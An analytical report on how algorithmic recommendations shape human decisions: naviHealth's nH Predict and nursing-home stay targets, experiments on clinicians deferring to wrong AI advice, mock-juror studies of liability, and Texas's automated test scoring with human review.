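The nH Predict algorithm estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. A naviHealth employee enters the patient's diagnoses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The program finds similar patients in a database of about six million, then estimates the length of stay and gives a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the tool in a 2023 investigation for the health news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

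The estimate is a prediction, not a recommendation. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, some of them needed longer, and the average doesn't show which ones. Past stays also depend on more than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and that the algorithm learns from those departures too. naviHealth has not published a study of the predictions' accuracy.

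### Frances Walter's 17 days

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage such stays, and nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days.

A care coordinator, also called a case manager, follows each patient's progress. Under the formal procedure described in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), coordinators are licensed professionals, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve further days but not deny them. If a coordinator cannot tell whether more care meets Medicare's criteria, a medical director, who is a licensed physician, reviews the patient's records and decides.

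naviHealth's assessments of Walter repeatedly cited the prediction. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited the 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. Her medical notes from that month recorded extreme pain, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. The insurer stopped paying on day 17.

Walter appealed. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed her for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

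A physician had signed off on the denial, as the procedure requires, but had treated the predicted length of stay as evidence that the patient had recovered. The prediction was based on other patients' stays, so it could not show that this patient had recovered. The case predates both UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth and the targets that Ross and Herman uncovered, so neither was needed for the prediction to influence a physician.

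### What a 1% target asks of a case manager

Former employees told Ross and Herman that the prediction became harder to depart from after the purchase. Internal documents show that case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101.

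One case manager had 27 patients when Ross and Herman visited. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% allowance would be less than five days for the whole group. A single patient who needed an extra week would exceed it, unless another patient left early.

A case manager would often miss such a target by chance alone. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, and a case manager who never influenced a discharge would miss the 1% target about 46% of the time. Across 100,000 patients, these differences would almost cancel out, and the company would practically never miss it. The target therefore makes sense as a check on the whole company, but one employee's result is mostly noise. An employee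 can meet the target reliably only by making sure that patients leave on time.

The change from 3% to 1% may exaggerate how much the target tightened. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, but the 2022 document didn't mention them. Counting short stays makes the target easier to meet, because even a patient who relapses and goes back to hospital on day three improves the case manager's figures.

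The target makes the prediction work almost like a rule, although no individual decision is compulsory. A case manager can support more care for any one patient, but then has to make up the days by shortening other patients' stays or explain the overrun to a supervisor. On paper, the procedure favours the patient, because a coordinator can approve care alone but needs a physician to deny it. The target gives the coordinator the opposite incentive, because an extension makes the target harder to meet, while a possible denial can be passed to someone else.

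Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. Other former employees said managers questioned repeated attempts to extend care and asked whether the employee needed retraining. Lynch also said a supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing. Appeals usually keep a patient in the nursing home for several more days, which count towards the length of stay.

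The documents are strong evidence that the target existed. The evidence that staff were disciplined over it is weaker, since it comes from a few former employees, and Lynch's dismissal had more than one cause. Neither shows how many patients lost care because of the target.

### The company's reply

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal". The company told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients.

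Most of this could be true without answering the criticism. Managers who never apply a target to an individual patient can still influence the decision about that patient by applying it to the case manager's total. The company's account of coordinators' powers is harder to reconcile with former case managers' recollections. They said they asked for extensions and were usually refused, which would be odd if they could approve the days themselves.

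The company has a better argument for its aim of shortening stays, and a shorter stay is not proof of harm. Nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home. One former coordinator supported the algorithm for that reason and added that going home lowers the risk of infection. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less of this kind of care and did at least as well as other patients, though the data mostly end in 2018.

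### What successful appeals can prove

Patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 in a case known as *Lokken*, after the estate of one of them. According to the AI Incident Database, they alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials based on nH Predict are reversed. In September 2026, people were claiming online that the algorithm had a "90% error rate", according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

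The reversal rate on appeal can't be taken as the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases, or with relatives able to fight for them, are more likely to appeal. Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* quotes the complaint's figure that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure is hard to use because most policyholders have no denial to appeal, so the share of denied patients who appeal must be higher.

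Federal inspectors have published better figures on a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility at all. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for denials that naviHealth had issued.

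Out of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18 and insurers reversed about 17. The error rate would be about 17% if all the unappealed denials were correct and 99% if all of them were wrong. Even the lower figure may be too high, because insurers may have reversed some denials after receiving new paperwork rather than to correct a mistake. The inspectors concluded only that insurers had at first refused some patients care they needed, and that the unappealed denials are also a concern.

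Patients who win an appeal against ending their stay may soon face another denial. Gloria Bent told Ross and Herman that she overturned two attempts to stop paying for her husband's care after brain surgery. A third denial came a few days after her second win, and this time she lost. Her husband went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. naviHealth said repeated denials can have good reasons, such as a new wheelchair ramp at the patient's home.

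### The Senate findings and the lawsuit

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled these requests. The timing is suggestive, but the figures cover admissions, not the length of stays, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that UnitedHealthcare also said the subcommittee's report mischaracterised its clinical practices.

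The subcommittee also found minutes of a 2021 meeting about a different UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In testing, reviews became faster and denials became more frequent, although clinicians still made the decisions. According to the minutes, the extra denials were based on evidence that the original reviewers had missed. This explanation may be right, but no outside party has checked it.

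The *Lokken* lawsuit is unlikely to establish how much the prediction influences staff. The judge dismissed most of the claims and kept only those based on the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The remaining dispute is whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. A physician who read the file and deferred to the prediction might satisfy that promise.

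The evidence gathered for the case could reveal more than the verdict. In February 2026 UnitedHealth Group opposed handing over employees' pay and disciplinary records, which it called irrelevant. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for missing the target. On 9 March a magistrate judge ordered broad disclosure about the company's AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, so a trial is not close.

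### Does a physician's signature help while the target stays?

Federal rules in force since January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a stay, but that the prediction "alone" cannot justify ending coverage. A clinician must reassess the patient first. CMS repeated this in a February 2024 memo. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected that the memo didn't explain how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the clinician's assessment.

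Several states have passed laws about who may issue a denial. Since 2025 California has required a physician or another qualified clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary, and Texas has barred automated systems from making a denial even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws would do little for patients like Walter, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. They also don't address the targets set for the staff who prepare the file.

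naviHealth already required a physician's decision while the targets were in force. Suppose 100 patients still need care on their predicted discharge date. Without a target, coordinators approve more days for 90 of them and refer ten to a physician, who wrongly denies one in five. Two patients lose care they need. With a target, coordinators refer 60, and equally careful physicians wrongly deny 12. Every denial has a physician's signature in both cases. To get back to two wrong denials, the physicians would have to cut their error rate from one in five to one in 30, with six times as many files to read.

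naviHealth's physician reviewers may not have read the files closely. In 2021, when staff complained that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said that the company was unaware of the complaint and that it trained its physicians to read every document.

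Sending a case to a physician can make a denial more likely. Until November 2023, naviHealth barred its front-line reviewers from approving skilled care for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Physicians had to decide those requests, and two people who had worked at naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the physicians usually refused them. The company said the cases were complex and disputed that physicians almost always denied them, but said it did not know the denial rate. In June 2024, after naviHealth dropped the restriction, the insurers that HHS OIG reviewed still denied 40% of requests from nursing-home residents, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Some of that gap may be justified, since residents already receive some care where they live.

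The physician's signature still has some value. It identifies a person who can refuse to deny care, and nothing published shows that the physicians had their own length-of-stay targets. But the signature also lets the company answer any complaint about the algorithm by pointing out that a doctor made the decision.

UnitedHealth's own records could show whether the target changed decisions. naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews around the predicted date, so many stays would end on that day even without a target. But if the share ending on that day rose when the target fell from 3% to 1%, and patients were no healthier, the target would be the most likely cause. In a July 2026 letter for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), two of its members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, requested related information from UnitedHealthcare. They asked how often it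 denies care again after a patient wins an appeal, and what it has done to stop predictive tools from "unduly influencing" its clinicians.

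## Doctors shown wrong AI advice, and how jurors judge doctors who depart from it

Staff at naviHealth suspected that one physician reviewer was not reading the records they sent. In an experiment, researchers can make sure doctors examine the evidence, and then test how a wrong recommendation affects their judgement.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each person heard 40 recordings, which they could replay, and saw a picture of each sound. The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in earlier tests, but had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten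 were correct, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

### How the doctors did as the AI failed

Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58% of the last ten. The recordings had not become harder. Half of the participants also answered before seeing each recommendation, and those unaided answers did not become less accurate. From the second set of ten onwards, participants did worse with the system's advice than without it.

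Participants scored 58% on the last ten recordings, where every recommendation was wrong, so they rejected most of the bad advice. They also rejected some good advice. Accepting every recommendation would have given them 90% on the first ten recordings, but they scored 81%. The one wrong recommendation in that set can account for at most 10 of the 19 percentage points they lost, so they must have rejected correct advice in at least 8% of cases.

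After the session, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The last set contained an extra clue, because the researchers had paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. This mismatch could have confused people by itself, but unaided answers on the same mismatched pairs remained accurate.

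### Why deciding first did not help

Having some participants answer before they saw the advice tested a remedy called cognitive forcing. The idea is that doctors who have already reached a judgement will treat the advice as new information to weigh, whereas doctors who see it first may be anchored to it. But the group that decided first did no better overall than the group that saw the recommendation first, and in the last ten recordings it did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. Based on the published spread of scores, that gap has a standard error of about seven points, so the trial is better evidence that deciding first failed to help than that it did harm.

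Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, perhaps because the 96% figure made them doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. That doubt could seem reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes the system is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. The doctor would then expect to be right and the system wrong in 0.75 × 0.04 = 3% of cases, and the reverse in 0.25 × 0.96 = 24%. On those beliefs, the system is right in eight out of nine such disagreements, and the doctor should switch. Writing down a first answer doesn't change this calculation. The doctor's mistake is to keep believing the 96% figure after the system's accuracy has fallen.

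Doctors who decided before seeing the advice could have used their first answers to discover the fault. On the same assumptions, a doctor would be expected to disagree with a working system in 27% of cases and with one that is always wrong in 75%. A doctor who kept count would therefore have found seven or eight disagreements in the last ten recordings instead of two or three. Few seem to have done so, since only eight of the 24 who decided first reported a drop in reliability when asked, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the advice first. Software could count the disagreements, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a failing system.

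Other evidence on the remedy is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more when they saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially if a language model's explanation came with it. Deciding first may help more when the advice includes a persuasive written explanation than with the heart-sound system, which gave only a verdict of normal or abnormal.

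### Pathologists and a real system's mistakes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a less extreme case than a system that goes from 90% to 0% in one sitting. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, they used a working AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumour cells, so if a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers used a minimum of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold.

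In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert's estimate crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. The rate among the cases at risk must be higher, because in many of the 560 the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct answer. However, an expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

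The AI still made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. An estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, so counting crossings misses much of the benefit.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated that the experts' final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. The countdown made the two weights almost equal. They call this anchoring, but acknowledge that averaging two estimates is sensible when both are about equally accurate. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although they moved less. The experts overturned 19 correct answers with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, at 28 points against 19,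 but that comparison rests on very few cases.

### Training doctors to doubt a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

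Assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received some flawed suggestions averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only correct ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Only three of the six suggestions given to the first group were flawed. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, scores on the flawed ones would be about 28 points lower.

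Some of that loss may come from not having correct advice rather than from being misled, because the comparison group received correct advice and no group worked without advice. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis unaided adds to the gap even if the wrong suggestion didn't mislead them. The trial shows that the quality of optional advice made a large difference to trained doctors, but we can't tell from it how many correct diagnoses they abandoned.

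A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to warn doctors when AI advice might be wrong. It gave 72 trained doctors suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

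A doctor who decides first learns only that they disagree with the advice, while the traffic light gives some indication of who is wrong. But the light works only if the other models catch the error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes the point that any second reader, human or machine, improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. Errors that researchers insert into one model's answer should be fairly easy for other models to catch, but a mistake that all the models share would get a green light.

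### Mammograms, and how far experience protects

Some of the largest effects come from a 2023 experiment on radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast scans and deciding on next steps. Each scan came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

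| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still misjudged over half of the scans. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a scan look more serious than it was. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Here too, the gap between results with right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit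 of good suggestions with the damage from bad ones.

A small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, fits the same pattern. Nine readers rated brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without the AI.

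Experience has mattered less in other tasks. It did not affect the results of the heart-sound trial, and it only modestly reduced the pathologists' reliance on the AI. Practice at the specific task may matter more than general seniority. An experienced mammogram reader has seen thousands of similar scans, but only a sixth of the participants in the heart-sound trial had any experience with digital recordings.

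Evidence from ordinary clinical work is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about individual cases, because a doctor could occasionally follow a wrong suggestion without changing the overall character of their notes.

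### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

Doctors can also lose accuracy by giving good advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

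By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so an average radiologist could have improved by copying its estimates. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards them. They became more accurate when the AI's prediction was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

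Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own. The second is that the radiologists treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although both estimates were based on the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone would only have made the AI less useful than it could be, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would have been without the AI.

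The two mistakes lead to opposite errors. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises the chance to 50%, and the AI, reacting to the same shadow, also reports 50%. The AI has added no new information, so the right answer is still 50%. The shadow multiplied the odds of pneumonia by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as new evidence, but gives it only half weight, will multiply the odds again by three, the square root of nine. The result is 3:1, or 75%, which is too high.

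On the next X-ray, the radiologist sees nothing informative and keeps an estimate of 10%, but the AI detects a faint pattern and reports 90%. The right answer is 90%, because all the useful evidence comes from the AI. That evidence multiplies the odds by 81, but the radiologist gives it half strength, multiplies the odds by nine and reaches only 50%. The same habit moves the radiologist too far towards an uncertain AI prediction and not far enough towards a confident one. This matches the experiment, where advice hurt when the AI's prediction was uncertain and helped when it was confident.

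*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* suggests that clinicians can accept a wrong suggestion because it fits what they already suspected and dismiss a correct one because it doesn't. The type of study also affects which error is easiest to see. Experiments that plant errors in the advice are designed to detect people following bad advice. Agarwal and colleagues instead averaged results across the unaltered output of an AI that was usually better than its users, where too little deference was the bigger problem.

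Doctors also differ in how often they accept AI advice, which averages don't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% of flags at first and 12% by the second year.

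The fall might mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, which would leave less time to question the AI's alarms. Patient mortality did not change, so there is no sign of serious harm, but mortality is a crude measure of whether individual scans were read correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist without AI advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, described a similar division of labour to Radiology Today as "role separation". Radiologists would then have no AI advice to defer to in those cases, but someone would have to be responsible for the cases the AI decided alone.

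Dratsch suggested a different safeguard in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). He said that making doctors feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. Whether this works depends on which decisions doctors expect to have to defend.

### What mock jurors say about a missed finding

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors, in an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist was being sued for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in another, for missing an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality,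 and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. The results for the brain bleed were as follows:

| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that agreed with the radiologist offered them little protection. The drop from 56% to 50% could be due to chance, since each condition had fewer than 300 people. When the AI disagreed, the figure rose by nearly 20 percentage points, although the radiologist had made the same mistake with the same consequences.

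Telling jurors about the AI's error rates changed their verdicts considerably. AJMC (2026), the *American Journal of Managed Care*, reports that jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they learned that many of the AI's alarms were false, which makes dismissing one look less careless. Bernstein attributes this to people assuming that AI is nearly perfect until told otherwise. When the AI also missed the bleed, jurors who heard that it rarely misses one may also have concluded that this bleed was hard to see.

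These results differ from those of the survey experiments on judges, in which respondents did not blame judges significantly more for rejecting an algorithm's advice than for following it. The kind of advice may explain the difference. A risk score predicts what a defendant might do, so a judge can reasonably say that nobody knew what would happen. The bleed was already on the scan, and the AI's alarm shows that it could be detected.

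Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of Artificial Intelligence Increase Liability?*, studied treatment rather than detection. They gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors did not similarly reduce their liability by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

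Doctors who rejected the AI's unusual recommendation gave standard care, but going against the AI apparently cancelled the protection that standard care would have given them. Accepting the advice was therefore never the riskier choice, even when the AI recommended something unusual.

### Legal protection from deciding first

The order of reading affects jurors' judgments, even though it did not make participants more accurate in the heart-sound trial. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the alarm. In the other, the radiologist read it alone and then again with the alarm. Nearly 300 people took part, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Almost 75% found that the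 radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

The second figure is close to the 56% in Bernstein's experiment without AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. The comparison is rough because the samples and case details differ. Jurors in the study were not asked for their reasons, but they may have seen two readings as a sign of care.

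A hospital could therefore have a good legal reason to adopt the procedure whether or not it prevents mistakes. Patients could still benefit, since an independent first reading may help doctors keep their skills and leaves a record of how often they and the AI disagree. But two readings take more time, and if a hospital doesn't allow for it, doctors may rush the first reading and do it mainly to document that it was done.

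### The price of dismissing an alarm

When an AI flags a bleed on a scan that a radiologist thinks is normal, accepting a false alarm usually means another test, but dismissing a true one may lead to a lawsuit. In Albright's model of bail, a recommendation works by reducing the penalty for some errors. The jurors' answers suggest that an AI alarm works mainly as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, by increasing the penalty for one error, which here is dismissing a true alarm.

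Suppose that losing a lawsuit costs the radiologist as much as 1,000 unnecessary tests, and that one missed bleed in ten leads to a lawsuit. If we take the jurors' 56% as the chance of losing when there is no AI, a missed bleed has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.56 × 1,000 = 56 tests. A test is then worth ordering whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 56, or 1.8%. If the AI has raised an alarm and the chance of losing is 75%, the expected cost rises to 75 tests and the threshold falls to 1.3%.

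That is a fairly small change, because the radiologist already had good reason to be cautious. The alarm could have a larger effect by making a lawsuit more likely. It leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can find, while a bleed that nobody noticed may never be discovered. If the chance of a lawsuit rises from one in ten to three in ten, missing a bleed is as bad as ordering 225 tests, and the threshold for ordering a test falls to 0.4%. A radiologist who still puts the chance of a bleed at 1% after considering the alarm would now order the test. The experiments can't measure this effect, because every scenario begins with a patient who has already sued.

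A hospital may want this kind of caution, since a missed bleed can kill and another scan is usually harmless. But a false alarm sometimes does more harm than an extra scan would. In the experiment on double readings, the patient had suffered a stroke and received a drug that dissolves clots, which is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. A doctor who defers to a false alarm may withhold that drug from someone who needs it. Neither radiology experiment included such a case, so we don't know whether jurors would excuse the doctor for following the AI.

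Fear of lawsuits also gives a radiologist a reason to follow an alarm but hardly any reason to trust an all-clear, since the AI gave little protection from blame when it missed the bleed too. That fear would therefore lead doctors to defer to positive findings, including false ones, but it would do little to explain why a doctor misses a tumour because the AI did not mark it.

### Jurors' answers and court decisions

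Mock jurors decide under different conditions from real juries. To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury, usually with the help of expert witnesses. Participants in these experiments read a short account and heard no experts argue over whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. They also voted individually, without the deliberation that precedes a jury's verdict. Most malpractice claims end without a trial, although lawyers negotiating a settlement will consider how a jury would be likely to react.

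The experiments therefore cannot show whether courts hold doctors liable for overruling an AI, or how much weight a court would give to an alarm. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, told AJMC he suspects that software companies will be better able than others to protect themselves from liability. If he is right, more of the liability will remain with doctors and hospitals.

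In Bernstein's experiment, information about the AI's error rates made jurors more favourable to the radiologist, so the outcome of a real trial could depend heavily on whether the judge lets jurors hear it. The defence would need reliable figures for the AI system involved, preferably from the hospital where the mistake happened, and would have to persuade the judge to admit them. If a hospital never measured how often its AI raises false alarms, its radiologists would not have that defence.

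## Automated grades and the people who check them

Marking is a good place to study advisory scores because someone else can mark a student's script again after the grade is awarded. In contrast, a court never learns how a defendant it detained would have behaved if released.

Schools and testing companies use automated grades in three ways. The software may suggest a grade for a teacher to accept or change, produce a second grade to compare with the teacher's own, or mark every script first and leave people to check only some of them. Seeing a suggested grade can pull a teacher's judgment toward it. If graders don't see the machine's grade while they work, any pressure to agree with it can only come from what happens after a disagreement.

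### The Texas rule, step by step

Texas uses an automated scoring engine to mark most written answers on STAAR, its state school tests. The engine learns from answers that people have scored. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state applied it to 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts.

The engine scores every answer. It gives a zero to answers that meet fixed conditions, such as an essay of eight words or fewer, or one copied mostly from the question or reading passage. Nobody reads these answers before the results go out. In third grade, nearly 16% of essays received a zero this way.

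The engine sends about 10% of the remaining answers to human scorers at random. It also sends them answers with unusual features, such as words absent from its training data, and answers where its confidence that a person would give the same score falls in the lowest tenth. The agency retrained the engine partway through the scoring period, and an answer went to a human scorer if either version flagged it as low-confidence. People scored 28% of all answers, more than half of those because of low confidence.

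The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score replaces it. Only a disagreement between two people can therefore lead to a further reading, however much their scores differ from the engine's. Two people read every essay that the engine sends on, and each gives 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for use of language. If they give 3 and 2 for ideas, the student receives the sum, 5 out of 6. If they give 3 and 1, an expert reads the essay, and the student receives double the expert's score. For short answers, a second person reads a quarter of those sent on, and an expert reads any answer on which the two scores differ.

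Hiding the engine's score from human scorers prevents them from deferring to it. If they did defer, the engine's errors could persist after retraining, because the agency retrains it on their scores.

The confidence rule flags the least certain tenth of answers however accurate the engine is, so it limits the number of human readings without guaranteeing any level of accuracy. It also misses answers that the engine scores wrongly but confidently. *CHiLLER* (2026), which describes a grading system built on language models, warns that such models can make confident errors that are hard to spot. In Texas, only the random sample would be likely to catch them. If the engine gave 1,000 confident wrong scores, people checking the sample would correct about 100, and the other 900 would stand unless the agency noticed the pattern and corrected the engine.

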